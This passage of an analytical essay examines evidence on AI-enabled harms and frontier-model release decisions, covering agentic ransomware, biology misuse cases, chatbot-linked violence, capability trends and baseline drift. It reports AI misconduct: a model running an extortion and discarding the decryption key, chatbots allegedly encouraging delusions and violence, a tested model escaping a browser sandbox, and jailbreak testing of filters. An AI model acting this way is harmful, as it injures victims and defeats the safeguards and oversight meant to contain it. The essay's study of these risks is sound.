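A year later, the security company Sysdig announced what it assessed to be "the first documented case of agentic ransomware", meaning that a language model had run the whole extortion, and named the attacker JadePuffer. This time someone was harmed. According to Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory*, the attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration files and discarded the key, so the victim couldn't recover the data even by paying.

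Sysdig inferred the use of AI from the attack itself. The code included long explanations of each step, which are typical of language models and rare among human hackers, and it corrected a failed login in 31 seconds. This is strong circumstantial evidence, though weaker than a developer's own logs. But Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, said in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, and that none of the techniques were new.

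The AI's mistakes may even have made the attack worse for the victim. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note often appears as an example in online tutorials, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. A competent extortionist would have kept the key and given an address that could receive the money. If the model made both mistakes, its main contribution was to leave the victim unable to recover the data by paying.

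Whether each of these incidents counts as a first depends on how a term such as "AI-powered" or "agentic" is defined. A company that defines the term differently can report a new first.

### Five biology cases without an attack

The biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 concern working scientists. One group sought funding for chikungunya research, presenting themselves as civilians although the work was to take place at a military institute. A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning, data analysis and writing. A third user had Claude draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses that explicitly focused on weakening the virus. The remaining two worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, though some of the compounds could also be harmful. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe certain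 agents vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic had good evidence that these people used Claude, but much less that Claude made a difference. In the influenza case, it judged the uplift limited because the work used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. Across the wider set of cases, it says the help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. Claude surely saved time on the orthopoxvirus application, but that work was still far from running an experiment.

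Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. They hid their identities and locations, but Anthropic doesn't offer its service where they were, so even someone with peaceful aims would have had to hide their location to use Claude. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, though a researcher might write vaguely to protect unpublished work or comply with secrecy rules.

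The company also argues that a lack of stated intent is weak reassurance. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a fair warning about state programmes, but the same argument would make any vaccine laboratory suspect, and nobody could dispel that suspicion using chat logs. Inspections, funding records and knowledge of the institution would be more useful than reading more of the conversations.

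These cases show that scientists whose research could have military uses wanted American models enough to evade the restrictions, and that they often succeeded. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the users already had training and apparently laboratories, so the cases don't document a novel harm. For such people, AI speeds up work they could do anyway. None of the five was a novice who would need a chatbot's help to start a pandemic. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats uplifted by Claude.

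News reports made the cases sound closer to an attack. Fox Business ran the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI*, and its story describes a blocked chikungunya request. But Claude drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application, and the venom and toxin work went largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from known weapons, and it acknowledges that such a filter can't reliably recognise intent in advanced research.

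CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* made a subtler mistake by reporting that the five cases "provide evidence of capability" but can't demonstrate that anyone would use that capability to develop weapons. Anthropic had written this about laboratory evaluations, and had offered the cases as the real-world evidence that evaluations lack. Readers would therefore have had trouble telling what the cases added.

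### Attacks by people who consulted chatbots

According to an opinion article in The New Republic, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology has documented at least five cases in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland. It is often clear that an attack took place and that people died, but it is difficult to establish whether the chatbot changed anything.

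If 40% of an age group uses chatbots, and chatbots have no effect on violence, about 40% of attackers in that group will still be users. Asking a chatbot about the attack is a more specific link than merely using one, but earlier attackers could put similar questions to a search engine. So the number of attackers who consulted AI will probably rise with the number of users, even if AI causes no additional attacks.

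A chatbot could contribute to an attack by supplying information that the attacker couldn't easily have found, or by encouraging someone who would otherwise have hesitated. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. The chatbot reportedly fuelled his delusion that the killing would right historic wrongs. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2023. The messages are evidence that the chatbot encouraged him, but they can't establish whether he would have gone to Windsor without that encouragement.

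The strongest claim that AI was decisive concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. According to a lawsuit filed by his family, Google's Gemini chatbot persuaded him that federal agents were watching him, and sent him to Miami International Airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared, and he later took his own life. If the allegations are true, the chatbot supplied the motive and the target, so there might have been no planned attack without it. Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that its models are "not perfect". A court can test these claims better than a newspaper can, because it can examine the full conversations and his earlier medical history.

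The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, left nine people dead, and the perpetrator had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI's automated system flagged the messages, but the company decided not to alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. Much of the criticism concerns whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, which is separate from whether ChatGPT made it more likely. Even if a chatbot contributed nothing to an attack, the attacker's messages could give its developer a chance to stop it that the same thoughts written in a notebook would not.

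### How far one event should move an estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate λ, the average number of times a year that AI causes some catastrophe. One way to express the initial uncertainty is a gamma distribution, which spreads belief over all positive rates. Its mean is a/b, where a is the shape and b is a number of years. With a = 0.5 and b = 50, the mean is 0.01 a year, or one event a century. This prior carries roughly as much information as having seen half an event in 50 years. If k events then happen in T years, the new mean is

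(a + k)/(b + T)

After one event in three years, the estimate is 1.5/53, or 0.028, nearly triple its previous value. After three years without an event, it is 0.5/53, or 0.0094, about 6% lower than before. This asymmetry isn't a bias, because under the same prior there was only about a 3% chance of any event in those three years, which makes the large increase rare and the small decrease common.

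The size of the jump depends on how firmly the researcher held the original belief. These three priors all have a mean of 0.01:

| Prior | After no event in 3 years | After one event in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 0.05, b = 5 years) | 0.006 | 0.131 |
| As above (a = 0.5, b = 50 years) | 0.0094 | 0.028 |
| Firm (a = 5, b = 500 years) | 0.0099 | 0.012 |

When two people who both estimate "one a century" see the same event, one can therefore raise their estimate thirteenfold and the other by a fifth without either making a mistake. Experts who give a probability should also say how much evidence they think supports it.

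Even after the event, the estimate is still imprecise. With the middle prior, there is a 90% probability that the true rate is between about one event every 300 years and one every 14 years.

The calculation also assumes that the event passed all four tests. If investigators conclude that there is a 30% chance that AI made an epidemic possible, the estimate should be a weighted average of the two results, 0.3 × 0.028 + 0.7 × 0.0094, or about 0.015. Counting the epidemic as a definite AI catastrophe gives 0.028, almost twice that. PromptLock should not have affected estimates of how often criminals carry out AI-run ransomware attacks, because it wasn't such an attack.

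### Attention and data

The political response to GTG-1002 came much faster than any outside check. Thirteen days after the campaign became public, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its letter drew on Anthropic's report and press coverage. On 2 December, US Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director and quoted Anthropic's claim to "the first documented case". Graham (2025), the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified at the House hearing on 17 December.

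The congressional letters gave the claim more authority without adding evidence, though Congress could reasonably ask questions before anyone had verified the details, since a hearing is one way to get them. Some coverage also exaggerated the claim. CyberScoop, in an otherwise sceptical article, wrote that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, when the company had reported about 30 targets and a handful of breaches.

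Violence shifted attention in a similar way. OpenAI published a statement on community safety the same week Altman apologised for Tumbler Ridge. The New Republic infers from the timing that the company had not anticipated such attacks. That may be right, but companies sometimes foresee a problem and act only after it embarrasses them.

To build a data series, somebody has to keep the definition fixed, search the same way each time and record the dull cases as well as the dramatic ones. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and research on it, lists one threat group under Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 under its September 2026 report. The two counts can't be compared directly, because the earlier report covered a single campaign and the later one covered seven kinds of harm over eight months. The list also omits GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that Anthropic describes at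 length. The groups aren't equivalent units either, since one label covers all the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who took data from thousands of organisations.

Cyberattacks are common enough that tracking them could produce useful data over time. For every serious break-in they handle, investigators could record whether the attacker used AI, for which steps, how long the attack took and what the victim lost. They would need to include break-ins without AI for comparison. Police could do the same for violence by checking every attacker's devices for chatbot conversations and ordinary searches on the same subjects.

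None of the five biology cases was an engineered pandemic, and waiting for pandemics to occur would be an unacceptable way to measure a trend. Anthropic could instead track the earlier steps it can observe. If it repeated its 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions every few months, with the same criteria, it could tell whether such work was becoming more common, at least among people who still used Claude.

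## Forecasting harm before a model is released

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, only testers have used it, so nobody else has had a chance to misuse it. Even a complete record of past AI-enabled frauds, break-ins and propaganda campaigns would cover only earlier models. Any extra fraud the new model would cause is therefore as hypothetical at that point as an engineered pandemic, and a developer who acted only on harms already observed from a model could never hold back a new one.

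### What a reference class is worth

The usual reply is that some forecasts rest on more evidence than others. Forecasters can estimate amplified harms from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, because people committed fraud and broke into computers before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends starting with this baseline, as the cyber-risk models described earlier did, and then estimating how much AI adds. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

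Past totals are a big help in predicting the next total. Americans reported $20.9 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025. If a forecaster expects a new model to raise that by 0% to 10%, and everything else stays the same, the forecast runs from $20.9 billion to $23 billion, which is a narrow range. But a release decision depends on the increase, which could be anything from zero to $2.1 billion. Past totals do little to narrow that range, though they let the forecaster convert each percentage point into about $209 million. For an engineered pandemic, the forecasters described earlier couldn't agree even on the starting level.

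The forecaster also has to choose the reference class, and two different choices are defensible. One is earlier model releases, none of which visibly changed the fraud statistics, and this suggests that the next one won't either. The other is inventions that made crime easier, such as cryptocurrency, which suggests that the next release might matter a lot.

### The cyber trends that fell short

Hacking should be a favourable test of extrapolation because the abilities involved are fairly easy to measure. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) tracks time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an estimated 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

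| When AISI made the estimate | Time for the horizon to double | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

The UK government repeated the eight-month figure when it announced AISI's first trends report. AISI nearly halved that estimate within three months of making it. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded the trends implied by both estimates.

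Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. A rough projection from its 16 minutes gives about half an hour seven months later on the slower trend and about 45 minutes on the faster one. AISI's suite contained six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but that could hardly explain such a large difference between the projections and these results.

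AISI warned that its curve was neither a forecast nor a law, so it had not made a failed prediction. Anyone who used the curve as a forecast would have been wrong, though understandably, since the February estimate looked solid. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. Such checks can show that a trend fits the past well, but they can't show that the next model will follow it. Estimates also depend on the starting year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it counted from 2019 and 5.7 months when it counted from 2024.

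By May, the test was almost too easy to measure the models' abilities. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Testing an early version of a model can also underestimate what a later version can do. After its first round of tests, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

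The trends got the direction right, so a government that relied on them would have prepared for the right problem, but too slowly. Extrapolating them gives a plausible minimum for the next model's abilities but a poor estimate of when a model will cross a given threshold. Predicting harm from ability would also require a forecast about attackers and defences, which AISI's tests can't provide because their networks are undefended.

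### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

Developers have to decide before these uncertainties are resolved. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), while saying it had not determined whether the model needed them. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include filters that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 measures against theft of the model's parameters.

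Anthropic's policy required the company to apply the stricter standard if a model reached the threshold, or if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. Most of its tests were therefore "rule-out" tests, in which a low score suggests that a model is safe but a high score does not show that it is dangerous. "Rule-in" tests, which would establish that a model is dangerous, are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

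The result closest to a risk threshold came from an experiment in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, a 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic didn't rule out the danger.

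This caution was reasonable given the size of the groups. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8. The upper limit was oddly chosen, though, because when the comparison group scores 25%, even perfect plans give an uplift of only 4. (Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative.)

Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score above 80% counted as a warning and one below 50% as reassurance. An exam-style virology test was no longer useful, since even an older Claude model beat the human experts. Every participant in the planning experiment made critical errors. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also described a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, which had found no sign of uplift.

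Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such evaluations measure the risk of amateurs developing bioweapons. A graded plan is far from a weapon, but Anthropic did not need proof of danger to justify filters that, by its own account, added only moderate computing costs and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Withdrawing the model would have required a stronger case.

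### Claude Fable 5: one model, two releases

By June 2026, Anthropic had released a much more capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra filters, went to the public. When a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

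In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons, though it found this "difficult to say with full confidence". It concluded that the model did not cross the higher threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. But it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

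The strongest evidence for crossing the higher threshold came from an exercise in defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

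Anthropic inferred that the model had erased the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but all six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it. With three teams on each side, one specialist's bad day could have changed the ranking.

Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and poor judgement as evidence that it had not crossed the threshold. The model sometimes noticed flaws in a plan and carried it out anyway. In another exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps when scrutinised. Anthropic couldn't test whether the model's biological designs would work, so it relied on expert opinion about designs nobody had built.

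Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so Fable would hand over most requests about biology and chemistry. Fable therefore got stronger safeguards even though it had officially stayed below the threshold. Another of its filters blocks attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models. Past events gave firmer support for this filter, since Anthropic had already caught people making such attempts on a large scale.

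### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this conclusion on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores at that point. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing.

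On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also meets it if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI didn't rely on that score, because the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on this test, and it found and used two flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI also worked with experts to have Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. The model broke out of the browser's sandbox and,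 on the operating system, turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

This evidence is much more direct than in either of Anthropic's biological cases. Testers can establish whether an exploit works by running it on their own machine, without hurting anyone. But the published demonstrations concern one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had unpublished results or generalised from these two. Generalising was sensible given what it had found.

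In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from saying it could not rule out a dangerous capability to finding one in 25 days. Anthropic first said it couldn't rule out dangerous biological help in May 2025, and 13 months later it was still unsure whether a far stronger model passed the same kind of threshold. The delay arose because testers can try out an exploit but not a pathogen, and it had little to do with the companies. A precautionary decision about biology may therefore stay precautionary indefinitely.

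Neither finding forecasts harm, because the damage depends on who gets past a model's safeguards, which no exploit test can measure. OpenAI released Astra two days after the September announcement, arguing that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. In a set of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other layers of protection were meant to catch the requests it didn't refuse.

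### Baseline drift

A company that wants to know how much risk a model adds also has to decide what to compare it with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the riskiest models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, allows either baseline. It describes a model with heightened marginal risk as more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", and those tools could include recently released AI models.

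If the baseline includes the latest models, it rises with every release. Suppose a company approves any model that raises a risk by no more than 15% over the previous one, and ten releases in a row each raise it by 10%. The company would approve all ten, and the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high as it was before the first.

| Release | Risk compared with the previous release | Risk compared with the start |
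|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5th | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 7th | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| 8th | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| 10th | 1.10 | 2.59 |

All ten releases pass, and the risk ends up at about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰). If the company had limited the total to twice the starting level, it would have blocked the eighth release. Competition speeds this up. If three companies each release four models a year, and each release adds 10% to the risk of the riskiest model available from anyone, the risk roughly triples in a year (1.1¹² = 3.14).

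Small improvements are also nearly impossible to detect. In the laboratory trial described earlier, detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate would have taken about 350 people per group. Detecting a 10% improvement, to 7.3%, would have taken about 25,000 per group. If each of ten releases brought a 10% improvement, a company that ran an ordinary trial after each one would probably find "no significant difference" each time. Comparing the tenth model with the original baseline would take only about 160 people per group.

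Companies have a serious argument for a baseline that moves as competitors release models, since holding back a model prevents very little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable one. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have safety frameworks that suggest they take rivals' models into account when judging the risk of their own. Under this approach, a company might weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

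GovAI replies that the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, tend to grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe product can add harm even if an equally unsafe one is already available. One careless company could also give all the others a reason to become less careful at once.

A company needs to use the latest models as a baseline to work out what one release would change, and a fixed date to decide whether the accumulated risk has become too high. Anthropic used both kinds of baseline for Mythos 5. It judged the risk of novel weapons to be low but higher than for any of its previous models. It also said it did not consider a state more likely to gain access to the model's unprotected abilities than to those of other models on the market, a statement that could remain true even if every model on the market became more dangerous.

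### Staged access and irreversible release

Developers can rely less on forecasts by releasing a model to a few people first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme. It spent the next two months strengthening safeguards before releasing Fable 5 to everyone. OpenAI likewise planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and then expand access for defenders.

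At each stage the developer can replace some guesses with observations. For its Mythos-class models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to recognise attacks spread over many requests. In early use, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered the new filters. Before launch, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a method that removes the safeguards for any request) without finding one, though AISI had made some progress in a short test. Staging can also inconvenience honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

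However, the first users are a poor sample of later ones. Suppose one member of the public in 10,000 would try to misuse a model. A group of 1,000 people chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of including such a person, and vetting would lower that chance further. A group of 100 million users would include about 10,000. A trial period with few problems is therefore good evidence about bugs and overcautious filters, but almost no evidence about how many people will later try to misuse the model.

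If something goes wrong, the developer of a hosted model can switch it off. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, and Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later. Whether or not the order was justified, it showed that a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly. However, switching a model off only prevents further use, and an attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written.

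Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will cause $100 million of damage a month. If the model is hosted, and the developer notices the damage and withdraws it after two months, the expected damage is $20 million. If the weights are open and copies remain useful to criminals for two years, the expected damage is $240 million. The same forecast can therefore justify a hosted release but not an open one. The gap may be wider still, because damage done with downloaded copies can take longer to notice.

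Irreversible releases also make baseline drift worse, since each open model permanently raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. It argues that developers should not base decisions about open releases on comparisons with their own previous ones, a practice it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

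An open-weight developer could still offer a hosted version first and watch how people misuse it for six months before deciding whether to publish the parameters. That would produce useful evidence about fraud and ordinary hacking, which are common enough to appear in that time. It would produce little evidence about the rarest harms, which would probably not occur within six months even if the model had made them ten times as likely.

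## Whether evaluators favour measurable harms or speculative ones

A release decision can only account for harms that someone chose to examine, and critics disagree about which harms evaluators neglect. Some think evaluators overlook whatever they can't measure. Others think evaluators focus on imagined catastrophes and overlook the people AI already hurts. Both could be right, because some harms are easy to count but hard to test for, and others are the reverse.

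### The streetlight effect and the McNamara fallacy

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. The name comes from a joke that *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013) traces to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In the joke, a man who has lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue around midnight looks for it somewhere else because the light is better there. By 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan was applying the idea to social science as "the principle of the drunkard's search".

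The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich named the McNamara fallacy in a 1971 speech, after Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense who had tried to manage the Vietnam War using statistics. In the four steps Yankelovich described, people measure whatever is easy to measure, disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value, presume that the rest isn't important, and finally say that it doesn't exist. McNamara reportedly added an "x-factor" to his list of measures at a general's suggestion, then erased it when he learned that it meant the feelings of rural Vietnamese.

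The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to look, while the McNamara fallacy is dismissing whatever the search didn't find. An evaluator who sets virology exams because they are available, but still worries about fraud, shows only the streetlight effect. Someone who concludes that AI-enabled fraud is minor because only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI mention AI commits the McNamara fallacy. Correcting the streetlight effect may take years of work on new tests, but to avoid the McNamara fallacy, evaluators need only admit that nobody knows how serious the unmeasured harms are.

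AI evaluators can measure risk by counting past harms or by testing what a model can do. The evidence on fraud is mostly counts of past harms, while the evidence on engineered pandemics comes only from model tests. A company that concentrates on biology may therefore be favouring what is easy to measure just as much as one that concentrates on fraud.

### What the Risk Catalog compared

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of what people worry about with what has happened. It sorts three lists into the same categories: risks that developers described, risks that researchers identified, and harms recorded in incidents.

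| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' risks but 27% of the incidents, and technical failures made up 37% of the risks but 24% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts overlook malicious use.

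The developers' list comes from model cards, the descriptions people write when they upload a model to Hugging Face. In July 2024, the site had 461,181 cards, and 64,116 of them included a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the uploader had left the template unfilled. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The percentages include duplicates, so a warning about bias in one popular card can count again every time someone copies it. The "developers" include anyone who uploads a model, even students and hobbyists. The 4% is therefore weak evidence about the evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic.

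The researchers' list, the MIT AI Risk Repository, contains 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The number of entries on a topic doesn't measure the effort spent on it. For example, a framework's writers may list six kinds of bias and one kind of fraud without having spent six times as long on bias.

The gap between 17% and 22% is also less certain than it looks, because people labelled the researchers' risks while a language model labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried the language model on the researchers' risks, it labelled 32 risks as malicious use that people had placed in other categories. Those 32 risks are 3.3% of the repository, so the difference in labelling might explain up to about three of the five percentage points.

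Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence operations made up 7%. Other malicious uses made up almost none. The researchers' 17% also includes weapons and cyberattacks, so their interest in fraud and influence operations alone must be smaller, which widens the gap. The comparison therefore probably does show some neglect of the most common malicious uses.

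The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 of them in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports that contributors had submitted. The database favours newsworthy harms and counts each incident once, however serious it was. A Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll therefore counts as much as deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

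Rao and colleagues acknowledge the media bias but defend researchers' interest in social and economic harms, which develop slowly and are hard to trace to AI. The same defence applies to catastrophes. A mismatch between a researcher's list and the incident database isn't necessarily a mistake, because a list that matched exactly would leave out every harm that hasn't happened yet.

### What developers' frameworks cover

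The safety frameworks of large developers are closer to the question, because they commit the companies to test for particular harms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, list the risks that 12 of these frameworks cover. Sorting their list by domain gives these totals:

| Domain | Frameworks that cover it |
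|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 |
| Automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control | 9 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 3 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Fraud, by name | 0 |

The count for cyberattacks includes Cohere, which mentions malware, and Anthropic, which listed cyber operations only as "under assessment" in a version of its framework it has since replaced. Bengio and colleagues also say that the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent.

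Evaluators do test for some observed harms, such as cyberattacks, which appear often in misuse reports and have real victims whom companies have documented. But they almost never test for the well-documented harms that individuals suffer most often, such as scams and sexual images. Their choice seems to depend much more on whether a harm could become catastrophic than on whether anyone has observed it.

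Biology or cybersecurity dominated the release decisions for Claude Opus 4, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and fraud dominated none of them. Developers still address fraud when their frameworks leave it out, because they train their models to refuse harmful requests and monitor for misuse after release. But a refusal test measures only whether a model will help a scammer and doesn't measure how useful that help would be.

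Persuasion is the clearest case of a domain being removed from a developer's framework. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI dropped it in the 2025 revision and left it to its usage rules and misuse investigations. The decision matters for both fraud and influence operations because both rely on persuasion.

A lack of tests can't explain this decision well. OpenAI had scored its models on persuasion under the old framework, and researchers can safely run such experiments on volunteers. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford measured persuasion with real donations, as described earlier. OpenAI may have judged that a very persuasive model wouldn't cause harm on the scale its framework requires. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 all list manipulation, so developers with access to much the same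 research have reached different conclusions.

### The complaint about hypothetical risks

Academic research is similarly divided. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers and laboratories. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities. People from the safety field presumably design many of the tests for frontier models, so their interest in future risks may shape what those tests cover.

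A language model classed 95.4% of the ethics and safety papers as disengaged from the other field. This is weak evidence of mutual hostility, because a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and most technical papers have no reason to. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational. The near-equal numbers of ethics and safety papers result from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered them, so they can't be used to judge which kind of harm gets more attention overall.

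Some critics want policy to depend on observed harm. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, citing its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk.

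These critics have a point, since evaluators' time is limited, there are already thousands of fraud victims, and two expert panels' estimates for the same kind of epidemic can differ fivefold. But demanding observed evidence doesn't reliably help people who suffer observed harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, used the same standard to argue against action on AI discrimination, saying there hadn't been "massive evidence" of a problem. Fraud is one of the best-recorded crimes, yet decades of statistics still can't show how much of it AI causes, so regulators who waited for a reliable estimate could wait indefinitely.

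### Whether to wait for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these statements and argue against them. They accept that evidence is indispensable but say existing evidence is biased because companies disclose selectively, some effects are hard to measure, and others have no precedent.

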